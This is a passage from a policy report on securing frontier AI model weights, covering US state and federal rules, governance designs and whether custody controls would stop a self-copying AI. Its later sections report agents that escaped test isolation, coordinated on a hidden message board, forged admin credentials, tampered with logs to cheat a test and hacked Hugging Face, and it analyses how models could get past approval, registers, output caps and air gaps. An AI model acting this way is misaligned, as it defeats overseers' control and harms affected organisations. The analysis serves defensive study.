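New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires much the same. The frameworks it requires must also cover the security of unreleased weights, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The law's original version would have let the attorney general read companies' unredacted security plans. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

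Illinois has gone further on checking. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union asks for more detail in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop, and must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code also lists theft of weights, including by the model itself, as a serious breach that they must report within five days. EU regulators are therefore more likely than California's to learn of a quiet theft. None of these laws or codes requires a company to reach a particular RAND level.

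### The June directive

The US federal government acted faster than the states in 2026, and with less warning. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing for new models.

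Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no quick way to tell Americans from foreigners.

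The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic believed the government had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had watched a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk was serious.

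Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce what standard it had applied, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

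Commerce relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 on 26 June by exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The government had withdrawn a model worldwide without touching its weights, which was legally new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, arguing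 that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The part about employees matters most for custody. Some companies might split the key to a backup among three people and require any two of them to open it. If two of the three were foreign nationals, the company might have been unable to open its own backup lawfully. Companies that employ foreign custodians now have a reason to plan for losing them suddenly.

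### A licence in all but name

On 26 June, the day Commerce relaxed the rule for Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The administration cleared the models for broad launch on 8 July.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and chose not to publish it, although only the threshold for covered models is described as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the framework's unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies invited to the White House accepted the arrangement.

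Public knowledge of its contents comes from people briefed at the White House. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that during the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. So the closest thing to a federal custody rule for commercial weights is in a voluntary document that only a small group can read. The document covers only closed models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it also stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, sources told Axios in another *Scoop* (2026) that it was still unclear who would review the models, and that there was no public standard for reporting incidents.

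Critics from different political camps say this amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. The order's wording contradicts them, and both companies released their models to the public within weeks. But Kessler, the export-control chief, told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Companies will therefore probably not treat the framework as optional.

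### What a working regime needs

A year after proposing its security levels, RAND published *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and examined seven American compliance regimes by their count, though their table lists eight. The regimes include the rules for nuclear reactors, high-risk chemical plants, the electricity grid, medical records and payment cards.

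Mitch and colleagues found that a working regime has four elements: an overseer with authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, more companies failed to comply. They also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and consulting the companies that have to follow them.

By this test, California has penalties but lets each company write its own requirements. The federal framework has strong enforcement through export controls, but its requirements are unpublished and several agencies share the review. Neither is known to include an outside check of how a company stores its weights.

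Mitch and colleagues set out four options and judge what each would trade away:

| Option | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections, government hacking tests and power to suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Only developers that meet the standard can sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
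| Industry certification | A consortium sets rules, hires outside auditors and can expel members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and get intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and two of them look doubtful after 2026. Self-regulation may rank as the least burdensome option, but Anthropic was under a voluntary system when it had to switch off its two best models. A company might prefer a strict written rule to a mild one that can change quickly. The federal-use option also looks weak for weights the government hasn't bought. It would suit a model like the one at Los Alamos well, because the agency could require the vendor to protect its own copy to the same standard as the government's copy.

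The proposals published in November 2026 mostly favour a larger role for government. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, in the law and policy journal Just Security, argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The case is strongest at SL5, where a company needs help that only a state can give, such as checking job applicants against intelligence files. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, in the same journal, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

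*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear sites and the Centers for Disease Control does for laboratories that handle germs. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

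### Cost and lost speed

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules may favour rich companies over small ones and help competitors in countries such as China that don't have to follow them. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, similarly thinks the limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

A country can also lose its lead through theft. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of its rivals, and security rules would shorten that lead by a month but prevent theft altogether. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the rules leave the company with a longer lead on average whenever its chance of being robbed without them is more than one in eight. The chance may well be higher for a company that is a major state's top target. It is probably far lower for a small company with an ordinary model, which is a good reason to exempt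 small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold.

The objection is stronger against reviews before release than against rules for storage. A 30-day review delays customers' access but does nothing to stop a thief who is already on the company's network. It could add to the risk if the government tests the model on its own machines, which would require another copy, though the executive order calls for protection against insiders and hackers during the review.

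### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to stop people from publishing. It hardly affects an order to guard weights that a company already wants to keep secret, but it becomes a problem when the government forbids a developer to release weights it wants to publish.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It relies mainly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish an encryption program. A district court treated the program as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people don't normally read. Weights are more like object code, since even the engineers who made them can't read them as text. The case set no binding precedent,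 however, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

Mark and Scher think licensing would probably survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights did count as speech, provided the system had enough procedural safeguards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build speech protections into any licensing system regardless. This is sensible, because the usual protections, such as short deadlines, written reasons and quick access to a judge, would be worth having even if weights were not speech. Anthropic, for example, got a letter without details and had to act on it the same day.

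Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle than free speech. Courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power without a new law from Congress, and even with one, the agency may write its rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

### Secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Some people want to apply this principle to dangerous AI. Mark and Scher, who treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, give an example of what secrecy can achieve. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

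A ban on publishing research is the kind of restraint American courts distrust most. To justify one, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which is hard to do for a whole field whose dangers are still partly in the future.

Secrecy from birth fits model weights poorly for practical reasons as well. Unlike a physicist drawing a bomb, engineers learn what a model can do only by testing it, so hundreds of people without clearances might work on one for months before anyone discovered that it should have been secret. The company could not then sell it to the public, even though a rival might publish a similar model within a year. Ordinary classification is enough for the clearest cases. If an intelligence agency trains a model on secret documents, it can classify the weights because the training data was secret.

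### Letting evaluators in

Strict custody can make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Evaluators who want to know whether a model will help someone build a weapon need only its answers, preferably with the filters switched off. They need to retrain the model to find out whether a thief could undo its safety training, and they probably need to study the weights directly to look for behaviour that a vendor has planted. They can do both inside the weight enclave.

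An examiner can check custody without access to the weights. They need the register of copies, the logs of key releases, the network plans and permission to test the system by attacking it. A leaked log would help a spy, but it wouldn't let anyone run the model.

Evaluators are insiders too, so a company is right to worry about adding more. If it gave six evaluators the same powers as its ten custodians, and each person had a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two were compromised would rise from 0.4% to 1.1%. The simple remedy is to let evaluators inspect but not approve anything. Mitch and colleagues also suggest opening government vetting programmes to AI companies, and a government could do the same for outside evaluators. California's law helps a little because it doesn't count access for evaluation as deployment, so a company can bring in testers without first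 publishing a report on the model.

Examiners who work at one company for years may come to see its problems as its managers do. Rotating them would reduce this risk, as it does for custodians. It matters even more who can dismiss examiners and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

### Who watches the custodians?

The controls that keep thieves away from a model also keep nearly everyone else away from it. If a company reached SL5 with a model that could do most of the company's research, perhaps ten custodians and a few executives would control one of the most powerful tools in the world. They might use it to break into competitors' networks or influence an election, and few people would be able to notice.

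The two-person rule helps protect an organisation from its members, but it does little for the public if the organisation itself misuses the model. A chief executive who appoints both custodians can usually get both approvals, and so can a president who appoints the heads of the agencies involved.

Government control raises the same problem. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, warns that under secret rules a president could give one party early access to the best models before an election and deny it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model may output. These cases are hypothetical and come from a political opponent of the administration, but the argument would apply to any president with the same powers. The think tank accepts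 that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to make any such power temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic similarly said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

A Just Security commentary on the June order questions the common hope that companies and the government will restrain each other, and recommends looking at how the new arrangements strengthen industry and the White House together. A company may accept official oversight because it brings early contracts, protection from competitors or influence over the rules, while officials gain early access to the models. When both benefit, neither has much reason to tell the public what the other is doing.

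It would be safer for a few people to hold the weights, while more people can see, and sometimes refuse, what the holders do with them. Weaker custody would spread power more widely, which is why some people favour open weights. But whoever had the most chips would gain the most, and nobody could reverse the release if the model proved dangerous. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

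### Splitting the approvals

The company, the government and an independent third party could share decisions about a sensitive model. They don't need equal powers over everything. For a company's model that a government uses for secret work, one possible division is:

| Act | Company | Government | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a full copy to a new site | Approves | Approves | Gets immediate notice |
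| Installing a new version | Proposes it | Tests and approves it | Keeps its hash and the test results |
| Starting a new kind of use, such as surveillance at home | May refuse under its contract | Proposes it | Must approve it |
| Stopping the model in an emergency | Can stop its own copies | Can stop its own copies | Reviews the decision afterwards |
| Destroying the last copy | Approves | Approves | Approves |

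The number of approvals to require depends on whether abuse or delay is the greater danger. Suppose each of the three parties has a 5% chance in a given year of wanting to misuse the model, and a 10% chance of being unavailable or unreasonable when an approval is urgent. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Chance that enough parties would approve misuse | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
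|---|---|---|
| One named party decides | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring any two of the three looks best for most decisions, because it reduces both risks. Requiring all three makes sense only for rare acts that can wait. The Pentagon refused even Anthropic's two restrictions, so it would certainly not accept a rule that let a vendor block urgent operations.

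The figures are invented, and their weakest assumption is that the three parties vote independently. A government that can cut off a company's exports can pressure it to vote its way. If the company always votes with the government, requiring any two of the three to agree is no better than letting the government decide alone. A third party that depends on either of them for money or appointments would add little. An inspector general whom the president can dismiss is a poor check on the president. A court or a body that reports to Congress would be more independent, though it would need technical staff with clearances. A non-profit might have the staff but would lack democratic authority, so it may be better at checking records than at deciding how a government may use a model.

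Hardware could enforce some of this. The third party could hold a share of the decryption key, which would give it a say over stored copies. For running copies, it could share control of the list of software and weights that the key server accepts, so any change to the model would need a new approval. These measures can't control what an authorised user types into the approved model, so a ban on some kinds of use would still depend on logs that the third party can read and the user can't delete.

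### Checking another country's custody

Two rival states that agreed to restrict a dangerous kind of model would depend on each other's security. If one kept such a model under agreed safeguards and a criminal group stole it, both would face the consequences. Each would therefore want proof that the other's weights were secure.

Inspection is difficult because each state is the one most able to steal the other's weights, and an inspector who learns exactly how an enclave works also learns how to attack it. Warhead inspectors handle a similar conflict by confirming a few facts and leaving everything else hidden. For weights, compliance with an output cap is a good fact to confirm. Each side could install its own counter on the cable leaving the enclave, and neither counter would need access to the decrypted weights. If the two counts agreed, both sides would know that the cap was holding.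 To guard against a counter that is also a spying device, the visitors could bring several identical ones and let the hosts choose which to install and which to take apart.

The inspectors would still have to check that there was no other cable. Seals, cameras and counts of the chips inside would help. Attestation would help less, because it depends on trusting whoever made the chip, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust an American manufacturer. Staff vetting would be nearly impossible to verify, since neither state would show the other its security files.

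Even perfect inspections would miss a spare copy at an undeclared site. Martin and Kelly's confidence in verification therefore seems better founded for large training runs, which need thousands of chips for months, than for weights already on a drive. A custody treaty could reduce thefts by criminals and careless handling by contractors, but the two governments would still have to decide in advance what each could do if a hidden copy turned up.

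## Which controls would hold against a system able to copy itself?

An AI agent that can operate a computer might make a hidden copy of a model without help from a spy or a government. Whether controls designed for warheads, plutonium and human thieves would hold against such an agent depends on what each control relies on.

### What a model would have to do

A language model can't read its own weights by thinking about them, just as people can't inspect their own brain cells. It produces text, and a program around it, called a harness, carries out any commands in that text. To make a working copy of itself, the model has to use those commands to get through five steps:

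1. Reach the weights. The commands usually run on a different machine from the chips that hold the weights, so the agent needs a route to the file and permission to read it.
2. Move the weights to another machine, which for a large model means terabytes of traffic.
3. Obtain computers that can run the model, by renting them, using stolen accounts or breaking in.
4. Run the copy, which means installing the serving software and the harness and getting them to work together.
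5. Persist, by keeping the copy going after somebody notices it or by making more copies first.

A model that is good at each of the five steps may still fail to complete them all. If it had an 80% chance of success at each step, and the chances were independent, it would complete all five only about 33% of the time.

### What the tests measured

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first well-known results in December 2024, after asking two open-weight models to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90%. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time in a 2025 follow-up. The follow-up gave the model direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to obtain a computer.

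RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covered more of the steps, with 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out, running a model on new computers and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20. That standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of meeting it. RepliBench also scores the tasks separately, so it doesn't show whether a model would complete them all in a row. The institute's measure of self-copying ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

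In May 2026, Air's team, from the research group Palisade, put an agent on one server and told it to break into a second, steal the login details and set up a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent | Runs | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Got the copy running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
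| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three Claude models broke in almost every time. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, Opus 4.5 moved them but rarely got them running, and Opus 4.6 usually did both. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started a working copy in 33% of its runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did. Both companies have released stronger models since, so success rates are probably higher now.

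The Claude and GPT agents, however, copied Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download, because their own weights stay with their makers. The files were unprotected on the agent's own server, and a few agents skipped the transfer and downloaded the model from Hugging Face. These results are good evidence about moving and running a model, but almost no evidence about gaining access to guarded weights.

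The servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, stored its login details where real websites rarely keep them, and had an address the agent already knew. Qwen3.5-122B also refused in 77 of 124 runs, which lowers its success rate from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. But the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone who holds an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

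*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tests the narrower skill of writing code that lets a model replicate. Five of nine flagship models wrote a program that replicated and whose copies also replicated. Two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters also succeeded, but none of the eighteen smaller models the researchers ran locally did. This too was a test of programming, and it included no guarded weights for the models to reach.

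A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try. Models have attempted it in tests that gave them a reason to, but the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025. This is only moderately reassuring because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using self-copying agents than about models acting on their own. Custody can do little about those criminals because every model that copied itself in Air's tests is already public.

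Anthropic and OpenAI have given self-copying less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and, according to Air and colleagues, dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. These changes may be reasonable, because a model that can't access its weights can't copy them, however skilled it is. But the safety case then depends on custody of the weights.

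### Finding somewhere to run

The amount of hardware a large model needs is one of the better protections against a runaway copy. The two smaller Qwen models that succeeded in Air's tests each ran on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B needed a pair of more powerful chips, which rents for $5 to $8 an hour. At that price per chip, Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 accelerators for Kimi K3 would cost $160 to $256 an hour, or roughly $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year. The newer chips that K3 needs probably cost more. A copy could run on one eight-chip server, though less efficiently, but even that is hard to hide from whoever pays for the server.

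A copy could run on hacked computers instead of rented ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Few company networks contain racks of AI chips, though, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

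Once a copy has a suitable server, it can attack the next one. Air's team gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers had prepared each target, and they stopped the chain after India.

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, each copy would need more than three attempts. In the third round of the team's main chain tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 6% of the time, so a copy would need about 17 attempts. Defenders can stop the growth by making break-ins fail more often or by finding copies sooner. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would allow 240 attempts at an hour each.

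*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that persistence can make up for a lack of skill in a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm used a language model that runs on a single chip. On an isolated test network, individual attacks often failed, but the active copies kept retrying difficult targets until an attack succeeded. Shutting down any one machine would not have stopped the copies on other machines.

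### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents completed some of these steps outside a laboratory in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and offline on a test of hacking skill, but they began leaving one another messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, an Argentine university's repost of METR's introduction.

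The agents ran commands on 41 servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that they obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, but does not list model weights among the items obtained. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

The intrusion into OpenAI's own network bears more directly on custody. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of servers managed as one, and reached the company's store of secrets. OpenAI's public summary mentions weights only to say that the company quarantined them and tightened access afterwards. There is no public evidence that the agents copied any weights, but it is unclear how much more they would have needed to do so. METR's investigation can't settle this because it focused mostly on the period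 before 14 July and excluded the attack on OpenAI's network.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and stealing weights would not have helped. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898 on the test) that OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents also didn't need to copy themselves to work in large numbers, since OpenAI was already running all 1,200 of them.

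OpenAI's clean-up shows how hard it can be to find every copy of a model, even for the company that made it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work that used the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. On 29 July, nine days after making the link, it found and shut down another snapshot from the same family, which had been getting little traffic but had not been concealed.

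Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. No model is known to have copied weights in any of the four cases. They are also poor evidence of how well Anthropic protects its own systems, since the targets belonged to other organisations.

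Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that OpenAI's agents went rogue, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the agents properly. Their objection is fair as to who is to blame, but it makes little difference for custody, because a barrier that fails against an agent looking for test answers would also fail against one looking for its own weights.

### Control by control

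Some controls depend on people's judgement or on software that an intruder can change, while others depend on a physical limit, such as how much data a cable can carry. A model can argue with a reviewer or exploit a flaw in a program, but it can't use either method to exceed the cable's physical capacity.

| Control | What it relies on | How a model could get past it | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
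| Two-person approval | Attentive people and sound software | Misleading requests, invented accounts | Not on its own |
| Register of copies | Software that records every copy | Making a copy that nobody records | No, though it helps a search |
| Encrypted storage | Keys that the model can't reach | Using weights already decrypted to run | Only for stored copies |
| Attestation | Keys inside chips and a list of approved software | A changed list or a flawed chip | Probably, against use on other machines |
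| Weight enclave | Reviewers who understand the code they sign | Harmful code that passes review | Partly |
| Output cap | The capacity of a cable or device | Compression, or a small model | Yes, if the model is large and its outputs small |
| Air gap | No connection to the outside | A forgotten link, or a drive that someone carries out | Yes, while it is complete |
| Chip accounts | Measurements that the model can't alter | Hiding inside legitimate work | Only against heavy use |
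| Destruction | Every copy being within reach | Having a copy elsewhere already | Only before a copy escapes |

Two-person approval was not directly tested in July, but the agents gained powers that would have defeated a weak version of it. They forged administrator credentials for the package service, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Agents with the same power over an approval system could have created both approvers' accounts. Human judgement also failed. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the agents' activity, including the improvised message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

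A person should approve any copying of weights, even if a company uses AI models to help review the growing number of requests. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent stopped because it doubted that it had permission. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first carried on as if someone in charge had approved. Reviewers with the same weights may also share the same blind spots, so approval from two of them is closer to one person approving twice than to two people approving. Any AI reviewers should therefore come from a different model family.

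A register of copies also fails, because a model can make an unauthorised copy without recording it. The July clean-up suggests that a register is still worth having, since a complete list of snapshots would probably have helped OpenAI find the last one sooner. But agents must not be able to edit the list, because some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own work. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors use.

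Encryption protects stored copies but doesn't constrain a model that is already running. Where keys are stored also matters. OpenAI's agents took a signing key from the package service and used it to create new administrator credentials. Agents using a different model later found that key material in the service's storage and used it to regain access. They didn't need to keep a program running there, because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted.

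Attestation is stronger because the chip's secret never enters ordinary software. Thiergart and colleagues require the secret to be stored where the rest of the server can't read it, even with full privileges. If the weights are encrypted when they leave the building and only approved chips can get the key, the copy is useless on any other chip. The weak point is still the list of approved software, so changes to it need two people and a system that no agent administers.

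An output cap works regardless of the model's goals or how persuasive it is, but it protects small models less well. Copying out the files for Qwen3.5-122B, about 119 GB, would take 33 hours at 1 MB per second and 14 months at 3.2 KB per second. A company that also runs small but dangerous models should therefore set the cap based on the smallest one it wants to contain.

An agent might also leave without its weights. Its notes and instructions may take up only a few kilobytes, which would pass through even the tighter cap in seconds. An accomplice or a carelessly written program outside could then give them to a model that anyone can download. Air and colleagues mention that substituting one model for another could reduce the hardware needed. The resulting agent would probably be weaker than the original and might behave differently, so the cap would still have protected the weights, the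 most valuable part, though it would not have kept the agent's plans inside.

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they weren't behind an air gap. They could reach the package service, and the agents made that service send requests to the internet for them. A real air gap has no such service, so somebody has to check each software package and carry it in. Companies prefer a filtered connection because this process is slow. OpenAI has since cut the package service off from these sandboxes and now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work. This is a large improvement, but both layers still depend on people configuring them correctly.

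Destruction is the control that self-copying weakens most. Melting drives and erasing keys works only on copies the company can find and reach. If a model had escaped, destroying the company's own copies would remove its best means of studying the model while the escaped copy kept running elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. This would help with copies on a developer's own servers, but not with copies on servers it doesn't control.

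### Copies that never leave

Output caps and air gaps control what crosses a network's boundary, so they would not stop a system from copying itself to another machine inside that boundary. A company might have excellent protection against theft and still have an unauthorised copy of a model running on its own machines.

An AI agent might break a limit on copies just to finish its work, without any plan to escape. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep an AI service available while an automated process regularly shuts parts of it down to save resources. The agent could do this by starting more copies of itself. Air and colleagues cite a similar 2025 study, in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster.

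An agent might create an unauthorised copy inside the network by duplicating the weights file within the enclave and starting it as a separate job. It might instead run a less protected model, since Thiergart and colleagues keep lower-risk models outside the enclaves. Or it might make no new copy and send extra work to one that the company has authorised. In July the agents did something close to this when they used computing time meant for separate tests to work together on Hugging Face.

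Chip accounts can reveal an extra copy if it uses enough power and computing time. The 1% gap in the earlier data-centre example would leave room for 12 hidden copies of a K3-sized model, and together they could do a lot of work. The company could narrow the gap by matching each job to a named person and purpose, but an agent with an administrator's powers might also create the job record.

Limiting copies through the hardware that releases decryption keys would be safer. If the company has approved 156 running copies, the hardware could withhold the key for a 157th until one of the others has stopped. The agents would need no access to this hardware, and the limit would hold even if they took over the cluster's software. It wouldn't stop an agent from misusing the 156 approved copies, so somebody would still have to check what those copies are working on.

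Confinement is much harder to maintain when AI models do research. The SL5 draft lets models run experiments outside the enclaves. These experiments use code that nobody has fully reviewed, because reading all of it would slow the research to a human pace. A model's own programs would therefore run on the SL5 network all day, and the confinement would have to hold every time. OpenAI's agents broke out of confined machines by finding previously unknown flaws.

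### Are defences against spies enough?

Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or remove their own weights, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their draft does not yet include measures specific to this threat, but they think defences against states already overlap substantially with those needed against such a model.

An enclave that could stop the most capable states would probably also stop a model from sending its weights out of the building. It would have physical limits on its traffic, signed code, and chips whose secrets the rest of the server cannot read, and these controls work equally well against a model. Parts of the draft already cover this threat. One reason it gives for shielding the racks is that an advanced model might send messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions.

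The overlap is smaller for the controls on people. A company can interview a custodian's references, ask about foreign contacts and restrict travel, but none of these measures applies to a model. It can compare one employee's behaviour with another's, but a thousand agents with the same weights may all go wrong in the same way at the same time. The earlier figures for ten custodians depend on their failures being independent, which is a very poor assumption for copies of one model.

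A model may also be better placed than any spy to get around these controls, because the draft expects models to carry out critical security engineering and help review code. A model could therefore help write the defences meant to stop it, which few foreign agents get to do. A company could have people write the code for the output cap, the key hardware and the approval system, and use models only to look for mistakes in it. That would take longer, but these programs are small compared with everything else a laboratory writes.

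A state trying to steal model weights needs its own copy, so keeping the weights inside a secure enclave defeats the theft. But a misaligned model might stay where the best chips are and influence the company's research from there. Even the strictest enclave would not prevent that, and it might make the influence harder for outsiders to notice.

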